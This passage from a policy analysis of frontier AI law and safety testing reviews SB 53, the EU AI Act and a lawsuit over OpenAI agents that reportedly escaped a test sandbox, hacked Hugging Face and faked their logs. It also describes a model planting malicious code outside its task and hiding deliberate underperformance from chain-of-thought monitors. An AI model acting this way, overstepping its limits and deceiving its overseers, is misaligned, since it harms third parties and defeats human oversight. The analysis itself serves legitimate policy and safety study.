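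### Does the duty apply before release?

Both sets of break-ins happened while the companies were testing their models, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers therefore dispute whether the Act covers the break-ins.

In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act begins to apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this reading some support because it expressly mentions risks from a model's "development".

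Under the official's answer, whether the law covers a test would depend on whether the test goes wrong, which the developer cannot know when it plans its precautions. The second reading avoids this problem but narrows the exemption. Much depends on which models were involved and whether the companies had already released them. A court may eventually have to decide. Until then, a careful developer has reason to treat its internal tests as covered, but others have an argument for ignoring the rules.

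### Too much burden, or too much freedom?

Companies objected to the uncertainty well before enforcement began. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years, complaining of unclear and overlapping rules. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act. Google signed the Code but warned that it and the Act could slow AI in Europe and expose trade secrets.

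Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports that the EU later postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027. The EU kept to its timetable for enforcing the duties on general-purpose models, however.

The complaint about burden is weaker for safety evaluations than for the Act as a whole. Only a few wealthy developers have to do them, and several had published safety frameworks before the Code existed. The complaint about uncertainty is stronger, because nobody outside the AI Office knows what it will accept as state of the art, and the maximum fine is large. In Calfee and Craswell's model, a firm may over-comply under these conditions, though how far depends on the penalty for narrowly falling short. The Act requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of a breach, so a developer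 that narrowly falls short should pay a much smaller fine than one that ran no tests.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, worries about the same open terms for the opposite reason: compliance still rests partly on developers' own criteria. A safety claim depends on decisions about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. In her view, developers don't have to disclose these as decisions, and nobody holds them accountable for making them.

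This criticism is slightly too harsh on the Code, which requires signatories to justify their acceptance criteria to the AI Office. But outside researchers may never see that justification. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would let people compare developers without forcing them all to make the same choices. In the invented example above, anyone could then see that one developer had set its limit at 40% and the other at 30%, and ask the first to explain its choice.

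The Commission could go further and reject a limit it considers too lax. It has the legal power to test the model itself and order more safeguards. However, neither the Act nor the Code defines an acceptable risk, so the Commission would have to defend its own definition against a company that knows the model better. Other developers would learn more about what "appropriate" means from the first decision on a developer's criteria than from the Code.

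## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois leave more to the developer than the EU's Code of Practice does. In these states, a developer writes its own safety framework and can face a penalty for not following it. Developers also set their own limits under the EU code, but they must examine four named risks at a minimum, and the AI Office can test a model itself. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027.

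California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024. SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent their models from causing catastrophic harm. According to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news outlet, it would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, after eight members of Congress told him the dangers were hypothetical.

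According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Newsom then convened a group of experts to propose a different approach. One draft of SB 53 still required audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, but the final law has no audit requirement. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give the new profession of AI auditors time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

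### The shared design

The main duties in all three states apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

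A large developer in California must write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report, which can be a system card, summarising its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. The developer must also report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services and send that office a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. It must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, although it has a defence if it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

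The New York and Illinois laws follow much the same plan. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, describes the outside audit as the main addition in Illinois.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
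| Outside audit of compliance | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1m | $1m, then $3m for later violations | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

### How much assessment the law requires

SB 53 requires developers to describe their approach to assessment in the framework, but not to run any particular safety evaluation. The framework must cover "how the large frontier developer approaches" ten subjects. One is "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Others include adding safeguards based on the assessment results, reviewing those results before a release, and using third parties to assess the risks.

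A developer can truthfully describe its approach without committing itself to much. It could describe its approach to outside testing as "we consult external experts where appropriate" or, arguably, as "we rely on our own staff". The developer also decides where to set each threshold, which tests to use and what happens when a model crosses a threshold. SB 53 does not forbid the developer from releasing a model that crosses one.

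The report on each new model cannot make up for a weak framework, because it only has to summarise the assessments that the framework calls for. If the framework provides for two tests, the developer only has to report on those two.

SB 53 does, however, set a minimum for what a framework must contain. It defines a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A document without any commitment to assess risks would probably not qualify, and the attorney general can seek a penalty from a developer that does not publish a "compliant document". The framework must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, whereas the EU AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Above this minimum, the developer decides how demanding its framework is.

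### Why a developer gains by writing loosely

Suppose one developer promises in its framework to give outside experts four weeks with every new model before release, and a second promises to involve them "where we consider it useful". The first gives the experts only three weeks, so it has broken its framework and may have to pay up to $1 million. The second gives them no time and still complies with its framework, even though its model has had less testing.

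In Calfee and Craswell's model, a firm can lower its probability of liability, F(x), only by lowering its risk, x. Under SB 53, a developer can also lower F by editing its framework, without changing x. Vague wording in a statute may lead a cautious firm to over-comply, but vague wording in the firm's own framework protects it, because the state has to prove that the firm broke a promise and the firm can say what it meant by that promise.

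A developer can also change its framework later. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this means a developer could drop a test, release the model, and only then publish the change, as long as it met the 30-day deadline. A judge might not accept this reading, since a developer must comply with the framework it has published, but SB 53 does not address the point.

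An early dispute was about this kind of wording. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity under the company's safety rules, called the Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards.

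OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card it published with the model. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such independence and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

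The ambiguity in the safety framework helped the company that wrote it, whoever is right about the model. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. SB 53 does not require judges to treat safety frameworks this way, but if they did, developers would have a good reason to write clearly.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the legal minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". Even so, frameworks seem unlikely to become meaningless. Several developers published theirs before any law required it, and an obviously empty one would attract criticism from employees, customers and journalists. Developers that signed the European Code have also promised the AI Office measurable tiers of risk. Lawyers seem more likely to go through an existing framework and replace "will" with "may", because breaking a promise can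 now lead to a penalty rather than only embarrassment.

### Penalties and who can seek them

Only the attorney general can sue a frontier developer for skipping a test it promised to run, whereas campaign groups can sue an American agency over a gap in an environmental impact statement. California lets employees who work on serious safety risks sue a developer that punishes them for reporting a danger or a breach of SB 53. Such reports may matter a great deal, because outsiders would see little sign that a test had been skipped.

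The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, and 0.005% for one that earns $20 billion. The EU's maximum is 3% of turnover. Fines for several violations could add up, but a week's delay to an important model might still cost a large developer more.

On Calfee and Craswell's account, low penalties and a single enforcer in each state make over-compliance unlikely. Developers may add caveats to their system cards to avoid being accused of misleading the public, but they have little legal reason to pay for tests they would not otherwise run.

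### What the Illinois auditor must check

From January 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Levi and colleagues explain that the auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls for compliance. The Act requires the developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor has to compare what the developer did with what the framework says.

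The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any deviations and recommends improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

In the example above, an auditor would find that the first developer gave its outside experts three weeks of access to the model instead of four, and would record a deviation. The second developer would pass even if the auditor thought its model more dangerous, because the required opinion concerns compliance. The opinion does not cover whether the developer chose sensible thresholds, whether its tests could detect the danger, or whether the model is safe enough to release. The auditor also does not have to rerun any test.

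Illinois requires auditors to have technical expertise in frontier model safety, so they may notice a useless test and mention it. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few such standards exist yet for safety frameworks. The same lack of standards has led some auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act to use a platform's own definitions. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who interprets loose wording strictly may lose a client.

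Even so, an auditor with access to internal records can tell whether the developer skipped a promised test or switched off a promised monitoring system, which a reader of a system card can't do. California's lawsuit against OpenAI includes an allegation of this kind.

### The Hugging Face hack and the duty to report

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. AI agents, models that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, escaped the environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, in effect trying to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

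SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the hack, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out soon afterwards. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services confirmed that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

The threshold is high because the law recognises only four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve death or bodily injury, one after someone tampers with or steals a model and the other after the developer loses control of it. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

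OpenAI's case may have been closer to the fourth kind than Snow's answer suggests. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. The state could still argue that the incident did not show a materially greater risk of mass death or a billion dollars of damage. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their independent investigation in late August, after Snow spoke.

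OpenAI had voluntarily given those investigators access, but it limited them to studying the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Under SB 53, the state had no report of its own to compare with theirs.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident, but he wrote that bill and has an interest in saying so. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but said in August 2026 that the law should go further. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who thought stricter rules might also help OpenAI by holding back its competitors.

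### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), this is the company's own count of incidents and does not mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

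Bonta makes two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, a consumer protection statute that bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a considerable number of people and its potential harm outweighs its social value. Neither is a direct claim for penalties under SB 53.

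SB 53 could still support the first claim, because a practice that breaks another statute can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI never put in place the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework. That allegation would fit SB 53, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks. However, he seeks the Unfair Competition Law's penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, not the $1 million available under SB 53.

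The older laws offer a stronger remedy in one respect. SB 53 provides only for a penalty, while Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests its models and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53 expressly preserves existing rights and remedies, so he could sue under the older laws instead. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court might count violations differently, for example by including misleading statements, but the order to change the tests would probably matter more than the money.

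The two claims also create different incentives for other developers. The deception claim depends partly on what a company has promised, so it gives companies another reason to promise little. The nuisance claim concerns the danger itself, so a company cannot avoid it by rewriting its framework. It is closer to the "reasonable care" that SB 1047 would have required, but developers would find it hard to predict how a judge would apply such an old and broad doctrine to AI testing.

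OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state appeared to be singling out one company for a problem every major AI developer has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta also alleges that the company failed to comply substantially with a subpoena served on 30 September. OpenAI denies obstructing him. It says it has briefed his office several times and found no other incident as severe (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

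Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems broke into places they should not have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). These incidents may help OpenAI show that the problem is hard, but they do not establish that its own precautions were adequate. NPR also reports that OpenAI had admitted failing to monitor its agents in ways that its researchers considered important.

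No court has yet ruled on either claim. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the case could produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand the other's documents. A settlement before trial might prevent that. Fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident, and the Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the whole industry.

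*California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) also describes a suit by private safety and consumer organisations that asks for a freeze on training and releasing models at five companies. These groups cannot use SB 53 to demand a better assessment, so they have to rely on other laws. Mills also reports that on the day California sued, OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during tests before release.

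### Towards standards set by the state

California had begun to strengthen its approach before Bonta sued. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes two laws Newsom had recently signed. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. New York City's bias audits showed why such standards are useful. SB 813 creates a system of independent verification organisations that can assess AI models for safety.

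On 18 November, two days after the lawsuit, the state's Government Operations Agency published recommendations that would go much further. The state, rather than each company, would set baseline standards. Developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and release, report more kinds of incident, and prepare verified ways to shut down their models. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could also cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

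A state baseline would remove much of the advantage of writing a loose framework, because developers could not edit it. But if it required only "appropriate" testing, developers would again have to guess what was enough, and higher penalties could push them towards over-compliance. A detailed list of required tests might soon be out of date, or grow too long for inspectors to check, as the American nursing-home rules did.

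The emergency powers are a larger change, since they would let officials overrule a developer's decision even if the developer had followed every procedure. These are still recommendations. Legislators would have to turn most of them into law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

Some of the same problems could be eased without amending SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, defends the law's basic approach. They argue that lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices, and the information they disclose helps the government check their claims and write better rules later. Several contributors to the report have since joined organisations with a stake in those rules, including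 OpenAI, Anthropic and the Office of Emergency Services.

Singer and colleagues think more should follow SB 53. They identify early choices that will shape how the law works, including how much detail the state expects in a framework and how officials sort through incident reports. The expected level of detail affects how loosely developers can draft their frameworks. If Bonta's office said that a framework needed more than "where appropriate" to comply, careful developers would have reason to write more, although a court might disagree with his reading. SB 53 gives no agency express power to settle the question by regulation.

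A "trust but verify" approach also needs evidence that officials can check. SB 53 requires only summaries of assessments, not the samples from each test that the European Code calls for.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override (pre-empt) the state laws, and SB 53 provides that it gives way where federal law pre-empts it. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, and Illinois passed its Act despite strong opposition from his administration. Attorney General Bonta has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

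Trump has preferred voluntary commitments. At the end of September 2026, he and the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord in which the companies promised "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The accord is not binding, so a company faces no penalty under it for breaking a promise, whereas California can penalize a company for breaking its own framework.

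Others want Congress to impose its own duties. In September Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large AI models immediately. Ro Khanna, one of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he still preferred federal regulation and wanted an AI safety institute to oversee the kind of training he blamed for the OpenAI incident.

SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own, provided that the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. Congress could pre-empt the states without meeting that condition. A federal law passed before January 2028 could cancel the Illinois audit requirement before any auditor had begun work.

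## What developers' safety evaluations show in practice

The American state laws rely on developers to test their models and act on the results. OpenAI did so with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026 after its tests found a capability that its safety framework classes as "Critical". Some other tests in the same system card were much less useful, and OpenAI had no clear rule for handling some of the bad results.

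### GPT-6 Astra, from test to decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement, which here means AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" or "Critical" level in one of these areas needs stronger safeguards. The table summarises the tests and ratings in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Area | What would trigger action | What OpenAI found | Rating |
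|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Critical: without human help, the model can exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | It compromised a widely used browser and an operating system | Critical |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: real help for a novice with a known threat. Critical: help for an expert with a new one | Above the threshold on three of the four tests for High, but on none of the four for Critical | High |
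| AI self-improvement | High: OpenAI uses indicative thresholds on research tasks | It fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, which was below the threshold | Below High |

For the browser test, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code and a goal, but none of their own ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours.

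Two targets are arguably fewer than "many". The security company Irregular also tested Astra and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. However, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on its "Hard" challenges rose to 39%, from 17% with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could have used the vague wording to argue for a High rating, but it chose the stricter reading. Seven months earlier, in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, it had read an ambiguity in the same framework in its own favour.

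OpenAI acted on the test results before releasing Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out a Critical rating and was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. By then the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, trained the model to refuse more harmful requests, and built monitoring that can stop a task. When Astra came out two days later, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

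The results of these tests changed what OpenAI did, so the tests were more than a formality. But some of the changes had another cause. OpenAI paused certain training runs for two weeks because its agents had hacked Hugging Face, and a real break-in would probably have forced changes whatever the tests found.

The decision to release Astra is harder to judge. OpenAI may release a Critical model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, another vague standard. OpenAI's leaders made the decision after its Safety Advisory Group gave a recommendation based on an internal report. The public has only a summary of that report, partly because the full version could help attackers. Four outside firms tried to get past the safeguards and found no method serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

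OpenAI's system card has about 250,000 characters with its later appendices, or roughly 80 pages at 500 words a page. Anthropic's cards are longer. One from June 2026 has 319 pages, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, and a later one has more than 200, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. These figures cover too short a period to show a trend, and they don't show that developers pad their cards. OpenAI used part of its card to report findings that count against its model.

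### Bad news in the card

OpenAI monitors its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering, for signs of misbehaviour. Astra's reasoning was less revealing than its predecessor's, and Astra was much better at controlling what it wrote there. When testers told the models to word their reasoning in a particular way, Astra did so in 60.9% of cases of similar length, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

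OpenAI released Astra anyway, because other tests showed that it was more likely to respect safety restrictions. The company was relying on tests of good behaviour to make up for a weaker means of checking that behaviour. It wrote that it would not accept further deterioration beyond a limit unless it found new ways to show that a model behaves well in unfamiliar situations. Outsiders can hold OpenAI to this only if they know the limit.

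Another finding contradicted OpenAI's own results. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI built a test that gave a model an extremely hard hacking task, which it could cheat on by attacking nearby systems that were off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on those systems in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, then gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes tried to plant malicious code in other people's software projects. It acted outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Later that month, AISI reported that Astra did this more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

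Both sets of results may be accurate. OpenAI had based its test on the last accident, and a model that behaves perfectly in that test can still go wrong in a slightly different setting. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing AISI's first findings in its own card, but a reader who saw only the company's test would have judged the model far too favourably.

### Twelve frameworks compared

OpenAI's definition of Critical was specific enough for a test result to trigger action, but many commitments in safety frameworks are too vague for that. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole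 process.

The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The gap was widest for governance, where the combined best practices would score 75% and the median was 20%. For risk analysis, even the combined best practices would score only 39%. This suggests that companies could improve their governance quickly by borrowing from one another, but that none of them has yet worked out how to analyse risks well.

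Most of the twelve companies qualified their commitments to major steps, including a pause in development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so standards could slip across the industry without any company breaking its own rules. Some had already weakened their commitments without a clear justification. As a result, outsiders often cannot predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept its commitments.

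Stelling and colleagues' scores reflect whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and a written commitment may not match actual practice. The criteria also rest on a framework that co-author Siméon Campos had helped develop, and another expert might weight them differently. Symbolic compliance usually begins with steps such as appointing a chief risk officer, which could raise a company's score without improving any of its tests.

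These frameworks predate California's SB 53 taking effect, so a new round of scoring could show whether companies have since loosened their wording.

### Saturated tests

Even a firm commitment to test achieves little if the test is uninformative. A common cause is saturation, where models have become so capable that they all score near the top or all pass the threshold, so the test no longer distinguishes between them.

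Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known software flaws, even when OpenAI gave it the least time to reason. OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws were in its training data, so it built a new set from flaws that became public later. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, so memorization could not explain the whole result. OpenAI has retired the two hacking tests it once used for the High level, and is considering retiring two of its four biology tests for that level.

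A saturated test of dangerous knowledge errs towards caution, because it keeps indicating that the model is dangerous, but it cannot show how close the model is to the next level. OpenAI therefore introduced three new biology tests for the Critical level. It found their thresholds difficult to set and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Those thresholds are informed guesses, and a model that scores below them is not necessarily safe.

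Saturation is more misleading in tests of good behaviour, where a near-perfect score looks like safety. One example is testing for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document so that a model will obey them. Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks in OpenAI's own test. When the security company Gray Swan used a collection of 1,810 attacks and allowed 15 attempts at each scenario, the attacks' estimated success rate was 8.5%.

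Repetition explains only part of the difference. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time. The rest is presumably due to stronger attacks, which an attacker would also choose.

### Weak elicitation

Testers call the effort to draw out everything a model can do "elicitation". If they make too little effort, a dangerous model may look harmless. For instance, a model that refuses to answer questions about viruses gets a low score on a virology test even if it can answer them correctly, and someone who later gets past the refusals will have access to the full capability.

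OpenAI deals with this by reporting a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. It compares both scores with a threshold based on human experts' performance.

| Biology test for the High level | Questions | Threshold | Astra's raw score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
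| Hands-on knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The adjustment raises the third test's score from the equivalent of 38 correct answers out of 60 to 54, which puts it above the threshold of 48. Astra would have reached the threshold if it knew the answers to at least 10 of the 16 questions it declined. These scores don't show whether it did. OpenAI takes the cautious view that it did, but this made no practical difference here because two other tests were already above their thresholds.

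A more direct method is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained not to refuse. OpenAI did this for the Critical biology tests.

Testers can miss a model's ability if they stop its runs too early, just as they can if it refuses the task. In a simulated network attack that AISI reported in December 2026, the median run by OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The fastest run cost about $50, which implies about 22 million tokens at the same average price. In an earlier exercise, AISI had stopped many runs at 10 million tokens. With that limit, it would probably have recorded only failures for GPT-6.2 Astra, which in fact succeeded in every run.

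### Models that recognise a test

A safety evaluation is supposed to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use. This is difficult if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning included the possibility that it was in a test in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% when it had the most time to think. Apollo, which had only three days for the work, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

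Models recognise tests less often when the tests are more realistic. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, and let Astra take the final turn in each. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these cases, still far above the 0.76% in the original conversations. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference remained when OpenAI excluded every case where either model had mentioned a test, so test recognition does not seem to explain it.

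These counts include only suspicions that the model wrote down. A model that can control its written reasoning might leave them out, and OpenAI's experiments show that Astra could do something similar. When researchers told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to hide this, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it underperforms unprompted. Still, OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to underperform.

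A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. In AISI's simulation, Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, and it may have attacked other people's software only because it thought nobody would be harmed. AISI was cautious about this explanation because other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

### AISI's hardened network

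The network test that AISI reported in December avoided several of these problems. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. AISI had planted a route for the attacker in its earlier networks, but not in this one. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete one of the earlier networks, did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

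Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of Zero Energy's research systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The models received only a goal and did original security research to reach it. This is close to the second definition of Critical in OpenAI's framework, so the result supports the rating OpenAI had given Astra three months earlier.

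Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' protections, and no human defenders were watching. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike those of most real organisations. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. The test therefore does not show that Astra could successfully attack a well-defended company, but the older model did not succeed under the same conditions.

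The result was useful because it could easily have gone the other way, and the people who built the test expected it to. It also led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to advise organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

However, Zero Energy may already be saturated. If two models pass a test every time, evaluators cannot use it to tell which is more dangerous, or whether their successor is more dangerous than both. AISI plans a new version that corrects the setup error and adds a starting point outside the network. Zero Energy took five months to build, and each such test may be informative for only one generation of models.

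### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit research group, has examined Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is low. The first review, METR (2025), found that the company's redactions were justified on balance. The following spring, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small, badly framed survey of its own staff, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. METR accepted the claim mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

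A more serious disagreement followed in November 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic had written in another risk report in August that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. METR's staff then spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

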